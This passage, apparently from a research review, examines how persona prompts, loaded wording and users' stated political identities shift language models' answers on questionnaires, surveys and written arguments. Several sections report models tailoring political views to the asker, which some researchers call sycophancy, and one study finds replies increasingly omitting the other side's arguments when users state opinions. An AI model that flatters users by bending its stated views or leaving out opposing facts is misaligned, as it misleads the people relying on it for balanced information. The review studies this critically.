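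Whether models move in the wrong direction also depends on the set-up. In the 2024 experiment, the left-libertarian label moved Mistral and Zephyr about two points to the left, as intended. Llama and Qwen hardly moved economically but became 0.7 and 0.5 points more authoritarian. The later experiment used tidied persona texts and slightly different labels, and it is unclear which change reversed the results.

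Some of the shifts are no larger than the effect of rewording the instruction. Without any political label, rewording moved Mistral's average social score by 1.5 points, more than the left-libertarian label did. Mistral's economic shift of 0.7 points in the wrong direction is not far above the 0.4 points that rewording produced. Qwen's shift of 2.8 points is much less likely to be a wording effect, because rewording moved its economic score by only 0.2 points.

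The team also tested GPT-5.1 with 100 personas. Both labels shifted its positions in the intended direction, and the right-authoritarian label shifted them visibly further. This is only a rough check that the general pattern extends beyond open models, because it covers one commercial model and so few personas.

### Short labels, long descriptions and the centre

Debevc and colleagues compared short ideological labels with descriptions, several sentences long, of a persona's economic and social principles. In the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the descriptions usually moved scores further from the baseline than the labels did, especially on the economic axis. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the length made no difference.

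The explanation helped small models less, even though they presumably know less about ideologies. Debevc and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply a long description to each new statement, but note that the models may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

The centrist persona had a different effect, making Gemma 3 27B's answers milder while hardly changing their direction. The model chose one of the two "strongly" options on about 60% of the statements without a persona and on about 25% as a centrist. Its share of left-wing answers on the economic items fell from 71% to 64%, and its share of libertarian answers on the social items went from 70% to 71%. Milder answers would bring the model's score closer to the centre even though it had changed sides on few issues.

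### Combinations that models rarely reach

Left-wing economic views often go with progressive social views, and free-market views with traditional ones. Bućan and colleagues found few results outside these two combinations in their main experiment. But none of their twelve personas specified both an economic and a social position, so the prompts could explain why other combinations were rare.

They therefore ran a follow-up with four personas that each combined two positions, testing each model five times per persona:

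- The "Solidarity Progressive" was left-wing and progressive.
- The "Patriotic Steward" was right-wing and traditional.
- The "Faithful Distributist" was left-wing and traditional.
- The "Open-Market Modernist" was right-wing and progressive.

All seven models came closer to the requested corner of the chart for the two familiar combinations than for the unusual ones, by 6 to 13 points on average. They still fell well short, with an average distance from the corner of 24 to 45 points for the familiar combinations and 36 to 53 for the unusual ones.

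The researchers also joined each model's four average positions into a four-sided shape, which covered only 11% to 33% of the chart. This is a rough minimum for the area a model can reach, since other personas might move it outside the shape. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini had the smallest areas, all below 13%. They again had the smallest areas in a similar test that combined economics with authority or liberty, and Bućan and colleagues note that these models stayed close to their usual position. Claude had moved as far as Grok in the main experiment, so a model that follows a persona with one political direction may respond much less to a persona with two.

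There are two possible explanations. The models may have learned from texts in which certain positions usually occur together, so that a request for left-wing economics also brings in progressive social views. Or the questionnaire itself may link the positions, because many 8values statements count towards more than one scale. For example, if agreeing with a statement on public childcare raised both the left-wing and progressive scores, a left-wing traditionalist would have no answer that fitted both parts of the role. Bućan and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They have released the scoring weights, so it should be possible to calculate how close an ideal respondent could get to each corner.

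The PCT offers a partial check, because none of its statements counts on both axes. Debevc and colleagues measured how often a model took the side its persona called for, where random answering would give 50%. The results for the largest model in each family were:

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen 3 32B: economic | Qwen 3 32B: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
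| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |

Both models followed the economic half of every persona fairly well, but followed the social half much less closely for the libertarian right and the authoritarian left. Shared scoring between the axes cannot explain this gap. With the libertarian-right persona, the social answers were almost the same as without a persona (70% and 69% libertarian).

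The authoritarian-left persona stands out most. Among the seven models larger than 1 billion parameters, an average of 74% of economic answers but only 48% of social answers went in the requested direction. The persona did move the models towards authoritarian answers, but it left them near the middle. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B took the authoritarian side on about 30% of social items, and the persona raised that share by 23 points. For Qwen 3 32B, the increase was about 15 points. These baseline figures from Debevc and colleagues suggest a milder description than their own, which is that the persona failed to move the models in the authoritarian direction.

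The models almost always gave an answer, so refusals do not explain the result. Their written answers often rejected harsh policies for left-wing reasons. For instance, Gemma 3 27B, answering as an authoritarian leftist, rejected "an eye for an eye" on the grounds that crime has social causes.

Some of these answers may be good role-play. The PCT's social axis includes statements about religion, sex and family life as well as state power. A Marxist-Leninist who supports a one-party state might still disagree that schools should instil religious values, and the test would score that answer as libertarian.

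Sakhawat and colleagues provide some evidence that the PCT's social axis mixes views on authority with progressive or conservative values. Across the models they tested, PCT social scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority scale of another questionnaire, SapplyValues, but a strong one (0.72) with its progressive-conservative scale. The evidence is mixed, though, because PCT social scores also correlated at 0.74 with the authority scale of a third questionnaire, 8values.

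The follow-up by Bućan and colleagues on economics and authority is more direct evidence. Their authoritarian-left persona, the "Vanguard Collectivist", included no reference to tradition. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen all reached the authoritarian-left quarter of the chart, and all seven models stayed clearly progressive on the separate society scale. At least some models can combine left-wing economics with strong state authority when the questionnaire scores authority and tradition separately. These models were newer and probably much larger than those Debevc and colleagues tested, so the questionnaire may not fully explain the difference in results.

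### When a stronger persona has less effect

Bućan and colleagues tested four directions and found saturation in only one, the economic left. Five of the seven models showed it on the economic scale alone, but only three (Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok) did when displacement was measured on the economic and society scales together. The other two, Kimi and Qwen, also moved back on the economic scale, but they moved far enough on the society scale to offset this.

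The models may have learned to limit how extreme their answers are, either from their training text or from post-training meant to keep them moderate. Bućan and colleagues point out that such a limit would fit research on how models represent ideology internally, but their experiment could not observe it.

The scale may also be part of the reason. Under the strongest left-wing persona, the models were already within 8 points of the maximum on average, so a stronger text could not raise scores much. This could explain why scores would stop rising, but not why they fell.

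The fall could come from a mismatch between revolutionary politics and the quiz. Someone who wants to abolish private ownership may disagree with a proposal to regulate companies because regulation leaves the owners in place, and the quiz would score that answer as a move to the right. Each strength also had only one text, so the strongest persona may have been less suited to these statements than the middle one. Testing several wordings at each strength and asking the models for their reasons would help separate these possibilities.

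Bućan and colleagues argue that saturation counts against the idea that models merely mirror the prompt, because mirroring should produce more extreme answers as the prompt becomes more extreme. But a model that faithfully imitated a revolutionary could also reject moderate reforms and get a less left-wing score, which weakens this argument.

Stronger personas also shifted the models' answers in more similar ways. For each pair of models, the researchers compared which answers a persona changed most and in which direction. The average correlation was 0.34 to 0.46 for the mild personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the strongest. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the questions.

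The models may agree because a forceful text makes the expected answer to many questions obvious, rather than because they share an internal picture of politics. Seven people told to answer as a hardline authoritarian would probably also agree on most of those questions. Mild personas produce smaller shifts, so random variation lowers the correlations more.

### Marxists, distributists and German party leaders

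Most personas in these experiments describe positions on a chart, such as "right authoritarian". Far fewer are based on political traditions, such as social democracy or nationalism, even though people are more likely to ask a chatbot to adopt one of these.

The Marxist and laissez-faire personas that Debevc and colleagues used are an exception. Gemma 3 12B's score as a Marxist was very consistent, typically varying by only about half a point when the researchers changed the language, instructions and other features of the prompt. But the score shows only that the answers were far left, not whether the model reasoned as a Marxist about class and ownership or just picked the most left-wing option each time.

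The Faithful Distributist persona in the follow-up by Bućan and colleagues also refers to a real tradition. Distributism draws on Catholic social teaching and favours widespread ownership of property. The study scored the persona by its distance from the left-traditional corner of the chart. This is a poor test of distributism, since a distributist may reject both state ownership and large private companies.

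*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing recognisable traditions. It had six commercial models play the leaders of Germany's parliamentary groups and respond to 418 statements from voting advice applications, online tools that compare a voter's answers with parties' positions. According to Bućan and colleagues, the models' answers shifted towards the position of the party whose leader they were playing.

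The main advantage of this design is that when a model plays, for example, the leader of the Social Democrats, researchers can compare its answer on a particular policy with the party's stated position instead of with the end of a scale. Party positions are still an imperfect measure of a political tradition, because they also reflect compromises and the demands of the next election.

The design also makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall, because a model may repeat a party's programme without working out what the party's principles imply. Bućan and colleagues report that Batzner's team recognised this problem, particularly for centrist parties. Questions about issues a party has not yet addressed would be a harder test, but there would be no official answer to compare with the model's.

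Batzner and colleagues describe the shift as steerability, not sycophancy, which fits a prompt that assigned the models a role.

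## Experiments that change the question's wording or the person asking

A user can shift a model's answer without giving the model a role. A loaded word in the question, a claim built into it, or a remark about the user's own politics may be enough. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested all three with a dataset called POLI-SHIFT, which covers ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply to only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

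### The same question in different words

To test wording, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for terms associated with one side or the other. In one pair, they proposed that the UK should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" in one version and "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation" in the other.

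The models rated their agreement with each version on a five-point scale, and also answered an open version in at most 50 words. Three of the tested models then scored the open answers from 1 to 5, with the source model and condition hidden. The final score was the median of the three. On a sample of 200 answers, it correlated at 0.85 with the median rating of three human readers.

The effect of a frame is the difference

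$$F = \bar{Y}_{\text{pro}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{pro}}$ is the average score under wording that favours what the study calls the "pro" side of an issue, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$ is the average under the opposing wording. Higher scores are closer to the pro side, so a positive $F$ means that the answers followed the wording.

For contested terms, $F$ averaged 0.74 points. It was positive for all ten models in both answer formats, ranging from 0.16 for Gemini to 1.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both in multiple choice. The effect was largest on Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest on immigration (0.28), even though "illegal immigrants" is the standard example of a loaded term.

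A shift of this size can leave a model on the same side of the issue, so the researchers also counted reversals, where the two versions of a question produced answers on opposite sides of the midpoint. Reversals occurred in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. But the closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of pairs, while Claude and Gemini reversed on less than 1%.

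Reversals were less common in open text (9.8% for the open-weight models, against 24.0% in multiple choice), and the open-text rate depends on the judge. It would have been 7.8% with Command A as the only judge and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. Chance probably doesn't explain most of these reversals, because random variation would produce them in both directions. Across all ten models, 7.2% of open-text pairs reversed in the direction of the wording and 0.3% against it.

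A model that reverses its answer when a label changes hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, since a label can imply a claim. A person could reasonably answer a question about an "unprovoked invasion" differently from one about a "special military operation".

### When agreeing with a premise counts as a shift

Premises had a larger average effect (1.14 points) than contested terms, but only because of the open-text answers, which premises moved by 1.55 points and terms by 0.55. In multiple choice, premises had a smaller effect than terms (0.73 against 0.92).

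The open questions were worded as if their premises were true. One question about immigration to the United States was how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. A model that answers both as worded, in 50 words, will explain the benefits in one reply and the harms in the other, and will appear to have changed sides, as would an economist who did the same.

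The multiple-choice version has a different problem. Here the models rated the claims themselves, and the researchers reversed the scores for the anti-side claims, so that rejecting one counted as a pro-side answer. If $A_{\text{pro}}$ and $A_{\text{anti}}$ are the average levels of agreement with the two sets of claims, from 1 to 5, then

$$F = A_{\text{pro}} - (6 - A_{\text{anti}}) = A_{\text{pro}} + A_{\text{anti}} - 6.$$

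A model that mildly agreed with every claim would score 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, a very large effect, even though its position had not changed. A model that strongly endorsed every pro-side claim and strongly rejected every anti-side one would score 5 + 1 − 6 = 0. The open-weight models averaged 4.29 and 2.47, which gives 0.76.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked how much of the gap came from models agreeing with everything. In 19.9% of the topic-country combinations, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sets of claims, and these cases accounted for 38% of the gap. In another 70.8%, they agreed with the pro-side claims and disagreed with the anti-side ones. The researchers conclude that indiscriminate agreement was not the main pattern, but that the multiple-choice result cannot establish that the models' policy preferences changed. The formula for the gap strongly supports the second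 conclusion. In the 70.8%, the models stayed on the same side throughout, so a positive gap means only that they accepted the pro-side claims more firmly than they rejected the anti-side ones.

The wording test avoids this problem because both versions make the same proposal. A tendency to agree raises both scores, so it cancels out when they are compared. The effect of wording is smaller on average, but it is better evidence of steering.

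### What users reveal about themselves

In the third test, the researchers put a short biography of the user before an unaltered question from a national election survey. One biography began "I am a Black man in my 40s", mentioned secondary education, and described the user as either liberal or conservative. The researchers combined three political labels (liberal, conservative and neutral) with ten racial groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education to make 2,700 user profiles. They left out Falcon, which had completed little of this test, and Gemini, which gave too few usable ratings.

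All eight remaining models gave answers closer to the pro side to liberal users than to conservative users. The gap ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers compared traits using partial eta-squared, the share of variation a trait explains after leaving out the variation explained by the other factors. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across models for political label and was below 0.02 for every other trait. The largest demographic difference was in Command A, whose answers to non-binary users were 0.28 points closer to the pro side than its answers to men.

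Two thirds of the biographies stated a clear political side, which left the model little to guess. The result therefore does not rule out that models sometimes guess a user's politics from age or race.

A model sensitive to one kind of frame may not be sensitive to another. Qwen 3.6 27B had the smallest wording effect of the open-weight models in both formats but the largest gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users. That gap grew from about 1.11 points in Gemma 2 27B to 1.47 in its successor, Gemma 3 27B, while the effect of contested terms in multiple choice hardly changed.

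Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a sharper difference between the effects of two kinds of user cue. They gave 13 models short news items containing evidence for both sides of a policy dispute and asked for an opinion. Some prompts included a description of the user, based on one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Others included a first-person argument for one side but no information about the user. Three judge models scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

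The researchers measured each model's response as the difference between its shifts under right-wing and left-wing cues. For Llama 3.3 70B, this was 4.6 points with user descriptions and 10.3 with stated opinions. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15.8 with descriptions but −5.2 with opinions, so the model moved away from the view the user had expressed. Kimi would therefore have seemed hard to sway in a test that used only stated opinions. Across the 13 models, the rankings for the two types of cue had a correlation of −0.76, so models that responded strongly to one type tended to respond weakly to the other.

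More extreme user cues also do not always have larger effects. Six of the 13 models shifted less to the right for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the most right-wing of the nine types, than for "Committed Conservatives". Fu and colleagues noticed that these models tended to analyse the more extreme group from outside instead of adopting its perspective.

### One sentence about the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel used a much shorter cue. In April 2026 they gave 1,643 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the PCT, a Pew quiz and a series of Pew opinion surveys. They then selected the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, added the two quizzes, and asked this smaller set again under six conditions. The two stages produced 30,990 answers.

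In the main comparison, the user asked for the model's view either "as a conservative Republican" or "as a progressive Democrat", or the question stood alone. On the 500 survey questions, the researchers recorded whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans:

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
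| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest of the six models. The PCT scores, which the researchers put on a scale from −2 to +2, also changed a lot. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73 when the asker was a conservative Republican. Five of the six models crossed into the right half. The exception was GPT-4o, which went from −1.12 to −0.50.

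The researchers also measured how far each answer was from those of each party's supporters, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average number of steps along the ordered answer options needed to turn one set of answers into the other. They divided it by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. The conservative cue brought the models 0.081 closer to Republicans and the progressive cue brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats, so the rightward shift was about eight times as large.

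All six models showed this asymmetry, but the ratio of eight is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one, the progressive cue produced no average movement towards Democrats, but the difference between the two cues' effects stayed about the same.

### How much of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when a score starts so close to the top of its scale that it has little room to rise. A left-leaning model has less room to move left, as in the persona experiments. The distance measure leaves even less room because its target is Democrats' actual answers rather than the left end of the scale.

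Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of Democrats choose them, respectively. A model that picks the second option is on average 0.65 steps away from Democrats. If a progressive cue moves the model left to the first option, that distance grows to 0.85. Such overshooting could help explain why the progressive cue left the models' average distance from Democrats unchanged, even though it raised the share of questions on which they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

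The shares in the table differ less than the shifts in points. Using the middle of each range, the conservative cue moved the models 45 of a possible 73.5 points (about 61%), and the progressive cue moved them 15.5 of a possible 26.5 (about 58%). These midpoints only roughly approximate averages, but they suggest that much of the asymmetry comes from where the models started.

Törnberg and Schimmel also considered whether training had made the models resist conservative cues. Across the six models, those that leaned further left at baseline moved further right for the conservative asker (correlation 0.80) and less far left for the progressive asker (−0.79). The researchers argue that models with a firm left-wing disposition should have been harder to move right, so the pattern points to accommodation, in which models adjust to their audience. But they also state that limits at the ends of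 the scale would produce both correlations, so neither is evidence for accommodation over a ceiling effect.

The first correlation could even come from simple arithmetic. Let $B$ be a model's left lean at baseline and $E$ its left lean under the conservative cue. Its rightward shift is $B - E$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(B,\, B - E) = \mathrm{Var}(B) - \mathrm{Cov}(B, E).$$

The correlation between a model's baseline and how far it moves is positive unless the end points rise at least as fast as the baselines. If a cue brought every model to 30%, a model that started at 77% would move 47 points and one that started at 70% would move 40, so baseline and movement would correlate perfectly. That would happen whether the models were pleasing a conservative, imitating one or obeying an instruction. With only six models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 also runs from about zero to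 0.98.

### Does the model answer to an imagined auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the progressive cue adds little because a bare survey question already suggests a left-leaning asker. Their evidence is the probe described earlier, in which the models predicted that an unidentified asker wanted to hear the Democratic answer in 75% of cases. On the same 30 highly partisan questions, the rate was 87% for an openly progressive asker and 19% for a conservative Republican. GPT-4o predicted that the conservative wanted the Democratic answer more often than the other models did, and its own answers moved least under that cue. This fits the idea that a model's answers depend on what it predicts the asker wants to hear, though it is only one model.

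The causation could also run the other way, with a model guessing that the asker wants to hear the answer it already favours. The probe collected this guess and the model's own answer in the same reply. The politics of the researcher or pollster the models imagined also averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the centre, and it is not obvious why a centrist pollster would want Democratic answers.

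A more direct test replaces the imagined academic with someone else. On the same 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a survey that came in the mail. The distance from Democrats rose by only 0.03 for the retiree and the ordinary American and hardly changed for the student, compared with a rise of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the answers leaned left mainly to suit academics, they should have moved well to the right for the retiree. Most of the lean remained without an academic asker, though the test is imperfect because these askers still had survey or school tasks.

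The evidence is much stronger for their broader point, that a bare questionnaire score does not carry over to other askers, than for the idea that an imagined academic asker causes the lean.

### Two asymmetries that seem to conflict

In POLI-SHIFT, by contrast, the models appeared to move more easily towards the pro side. Pro-side terms and premises together moved the answers 0.74 points in that direction from the survey baseline, while anti-side versions moved them only 0.23 points the other way.

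It is unclear whether this contradicts Törnberg and Schimmel, partly because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues never define "pro" for each topic. In their examples, the pro side is favourable to immigrants and supports aid to Ukraine, and liberal users moved every model towards it, so it seems to match the liberal side on the whole. The match is less clear for some topics, such as Brexit, where "pro" could mean support for leaving the European Union or for staying in.

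Even if "pro" always meant "left", the two figures would not show that the models follow left-wing wording more readily. The baseline used election-survey questions, such as whether federal spending on the environment should rise, while the framed questions were new. If the new questions drew slightly more pro-side answers whichever way they were framed, the pro-side shift would look larger and the opposite one smaller. An offset of a quarter of a point would turn equal shifts of 0.49 in each direction into the reported result.

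The user biographies are a fairer comparison because the survey question stayed the same and the frame was again information about the person asking. Here the two studies do disagree. Six of the eight models in POLI-SHIFT moved further from their answers to a neutrally labeled user when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative. The average shift was 0.63 points for liberals and 0.41 for conservatives. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout moved further for conservatives.

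The choice of questions may explain part of this. Törnberg and Schimmel used the most partisan questions they could find. The models already tended to side with Democrats on these, and the study's measure can miss further movement to the left. Its cues also named a party. The two studies used different baselines too, with one using a question with no stated asker and the other a user with a neutral label. If describing a neutral user already moves a model slightly to the right, as describing an ordinary American did, then measuring from that baseline makes the shift for a conservative look smaller and the shift for a liberal look larger.

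The studies also tested different models. Giving the same models both sets of questions, with both kinds of cue and both reference points, would show which difference matters. Until someone runs this test, the claim that user cues push models further right than left should apply only to questions like the 500 that Törnberg and Schimmel chose.

### Sycophancy, useful adaptation or role-playing

Researchers also disagree about what to call these shifts. Törnberg and Schimmel call them sycophancy. They think "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might work as a soft instruction to write like a conservative, and that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes. They argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models predicted Democratic answers even when the prompt contained no instruction, and the models with the strongest left lean moved most. The second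 argument is weak, because perfect instruction-following would bring every model to the same position, so the models that started furthest left would still move most.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues use the more neutral term "ideological mimicry" and do not attribute the behavior to a particular stage of training. Bućan and colleagues, whose prompts assigned the model a role, use the term "steerability". According to Fu and colleagues, Batzner and colleagues distinguished cues about the user, which began with "I am", from roles assigned to the model, which began with "You are".

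In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) compared these two forms. They gave three models German survey questions about environmental attitudes and introduced each of six professional roles, such as chief financial officer, once with "You are" and once with "I am". The table shows the average shift in answers across two scales from 0 to 10.

| Model | "You are a..." | "I am a..." |
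|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

Grok's and GPT-5.2's answers moved further when the models were assigned a role than when the user stated an identity, but even for GPT-5.2 the user's identity had more than half the effect of an assigned role. Claude's answers moved further in response to the user's identity. Kunkel and colleagues call the shift caused by "I am" prompts sycophancy and describe it as undesirable. Yet in another part of the study, they score a model as more accurate when "I am" prompts bring its answers closer to those of the corresponding group of Germans.

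The argument that adapting to users is useful comes mainly from companies that offer personalised assistants. Fu and colleagues describe developers encouraging users to share their professions and values to get more relevant help. This makes sense for some questions. A landlord and a tenant who ask how a rent cap would affect them should get different answers, but the same facts about construction. The argument for tailoring is weaker when the user asks for the model's own view, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's study.

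It is weaker still if the model adapts by leaving things out. In the study by Fu and colleagues, judges marked replies that presented one side's facts or arguments but omitted the other's. The share of such replies rose from 9% without a user cue to 20% when the prompt described the user and 28% when it stated an opinion.

The same study has the best evidence on whether responding to a user is a form of role-playing. The researchers gave five of the models a political role, along with a user who had an identity, an opinion or both. The assigned role explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's cues then moved them. The role mostly set the starting point, and the user's cues shifted the answer by a similar amount from there. This suggests that the models were not treating the user's identity as a part to play,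 because a conflicting assigned role should then have largely displaced it.

This suggests that role-playing and responding to a user are at least partly separate, but it doesn't show that responding to a user is sycophancy. The prompt described the task as "providing an analysis for a user" and then gave the user's background, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the reply.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the user state an identity and a conflicting wish, such as "I am a conservative Republican, and I'm tired of chatbots that agree with me." A model that imitates the user should still move right, while one that tries to please should move less, or even left. The same user could also ask which policy would suit them and which policy the model thinks is best, as two separate questions. If the model is adapting usefully to the user, only the first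 answer should change.

Such an experiment would also need a control that none of these studies included, in which the user mentions a conservative Republican only in passing, perhaps a neighbour. If the answer still moved right, the words "conservative Republican" would be enough to shift it, even when they describe neither the user nor a role the model has been asked to play.

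## Written arguments and simulated debates

Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire score whether a model playing a Marxist worked out what follows from Marxist premises or reproduced the answer Marxists usually give. They have a better chance with a written argument, because it contains reasons as well as a conclusion.

### What would count as reasoning

A fair test needs issues on which the tradition has no stock answer. Suppose a city plans to auction the right to fly delivery drones above its streets. A Marxist could object that the city is turning something everyone shares into a private source of income, while a nationalist would want to know who owns the drone firms. A model that reaches these positions for these reasons has at least applied a premise of the tradition to a new case.

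People within a political tradition also recognise drawbacks in their own positions and disagree with one another. A social democrat should notice that the airspace auction pays for public services but may put the noise over the poorest districts. Libertarians could disagree about whether the city has anything to sell, since some would hold that landowners own the air above their plots and others that nobody owns it, so anyone may fly. If a model has learned something of the libertarian tradition, it should produce both positions at least occasionally when asked for a libertarian view a hundred times. A model that gives the same argument every time has probably learned a stereotype.

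The most direct test is to change a premise and see whether the conclusion changes where it should. In the rent-cap example, a prompt could stipulate that even a moderate cap halves new building. The social democrat should then hesitate to support the cap, while the libertarian has no reason to reconsider. A model that matches answers to labels would leave both conclusions unchanged.

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) applies this idea to values. It gives models a moral orientation and measures the political position that follows, because earlier work had shown that moral and political answers go together but had not varied the moral side by itself. The prompt names no ideology, so the model can't just repeat what conservatives think. It can still rely on association, though, since American writing that stresses loyalty and authority tends to be conservative. A harder test would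 use cases where a value conflicts with its usual politics. For instance, someone who puts loyalty first has a reason not to cross a picket line, even though unions are mostly a cause of the left.

### Reasons for a verdict the prompt has already fixed

In an early, narrower experiment, Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, gave models a short scenario, a political identity ("liberal" or "conservative") and a verdict (moral or immoral), and had them explain the verdict in about 50 words. The experiment used 3,000 scenarios and four models: three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's open model OPT-30B.

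He scored the texts with word lists from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human morality rests on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Research in the United States has found that liberals appeal mostly to the first two, while conservatives use all five more evenly. If $w_f$ is the number of words in a text that belong to foundation $f$, that foundation's share is

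$$P(f) = \frac{w_f}{\sum_{f'} w_{f'}}$$

and the effect of the political identity is the difference between the liberal and the conservative text, $\Delta_f = P_{\text{lib}}(f) - P_{\text{con}}(f)$. The theory predicts a positive difference for care and fairness and a negative one for the other three.

Simmons made 60 comparisons, covering five foundations, four models and three word lists. The difference had the predicted sign in 49 of them and was smaller than one point in all 11 exceptions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons are not independent. The three lists scored the same texts, and the shares in each text add up to one, so the five differences must add up to zero. A rise in care and fairness forces a fall somewhere among the other three foundations.

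The word lists also ignore whether a text is for or against a value. Simmons merged the "virtue" and "vice" words for each foundation, so "loyalty" and "betrayal" count the same. And because the prompt supplied the verdict, the models had no conclusion to reach. The experiment still shows that even the models of 2022 could argue for a given verdict in the vocabulary of either side.

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether an assigned value carries over to a different task. When asked for a donation, models prompted to prioritise avoiding harm gave 39% less than models prompted to prioritise loyalty. The prompt therefore affected behaviour outside the questionnaire, but it is hard to see how the result follows from the values. A person who cares most about avoiding harm would seem to have at least as much reason to give as a loyal one. The effect may come more from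 the words in the prompt than from any inference based on them.

The written answers that Debevc and colleagues collected look more like reasoning. In the role of an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. In the same role, the 12-billion-parameter version rejected putting punishment before rehabilitation, and wrote about poverty and inequality. These arguments start from the assigned premises and reach conclusions that a socialist could hold.

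But the models mostly give libertarian answers like these without any persona. A model that kept its default conclusion and changed only its reasons would produce the same texts, and *Moral Mimicry* explicitly prompted models to do this. Debevc and colleagues selected the answers as illustrations and do not estimate how common either pattern is. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the assigned premises lead to a different answer from the model's default, such as whether a state that takes over a factory owes its former owners compensation.

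A model's principles may be only loosely linked to its conclusions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgements on concrete cases. Barmettler compared questionnaire answers with votes on Swiss referenda and found a similar gap in the models' default politics. A persona prompt that consists of principles could easily have the same problem.

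### The same persona in an essay, a post and a chat

A persona that changes a model's answers to a questionnaire may have less effect when the model writes something else. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested this with five open models: Qwen 2.5 32B, Ministral 8B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used four political personas, one for each quadrant of the PCT, as well as personas defined by mood, occupation and personality.

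Each persona answered a questionnaire, wrote an 800-word personal story, produced 20 Facebook updates and replied to eight everyday questions, such as what music it liked. In a fifth task, a second, very small model responded to the reply, and the persona model answered once more. GPT-4o judged which traits each text expressed. On 100 examples, its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with two equally common labels, 0.68 would mean agreement on 84% of texts.

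The researchers measured consistency as entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x} P(x) \log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

$P(x)$ is the share of texts with label $x$, and $|X|$ is the number of possible labels. $H$ is 0 if every text by a left-wing persona reads as left-wing, 0.47 if nine in ten do, and 1 if the texts are split evenly across the labels. The next table shows how consistently each model expressed its assigned trait.

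| Model | Mood persona | Political persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The political personas were less consistent in every model. They still had a clear effect, because the entropy of the political labels was between 0.71 and 0.92 when the persona was not about politics.

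The average of 0.41 probably reflects a persona that shows reliably in some tasks and not at all in others, rather than one that is slightly unreliable everywhere. For Qwen, the standard deviation across tasks was 0.46, larger than the average. Reusens and colleagues found high consistency in questionnaires, stories and posts, but much lower consistency in the two chat tasks, where traits assigned by the prompt were statistically no more consistent than unassigned ones.

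This result does not clearly show that the model lost the persona, because the researchers counted neutral texts as random ones. A persona that says nothing political therefore scores the same as one that contradicts itself. Their own reading of the texts suggested that the personas were leaving politics out. A libertarian asked about music will normally talk about music, and a model that brought up taxation would be less realistic. The result matters more to someone who wants a political character in a product than to someone testing whether the model has lost the role.

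### Stereotypes and real respondents

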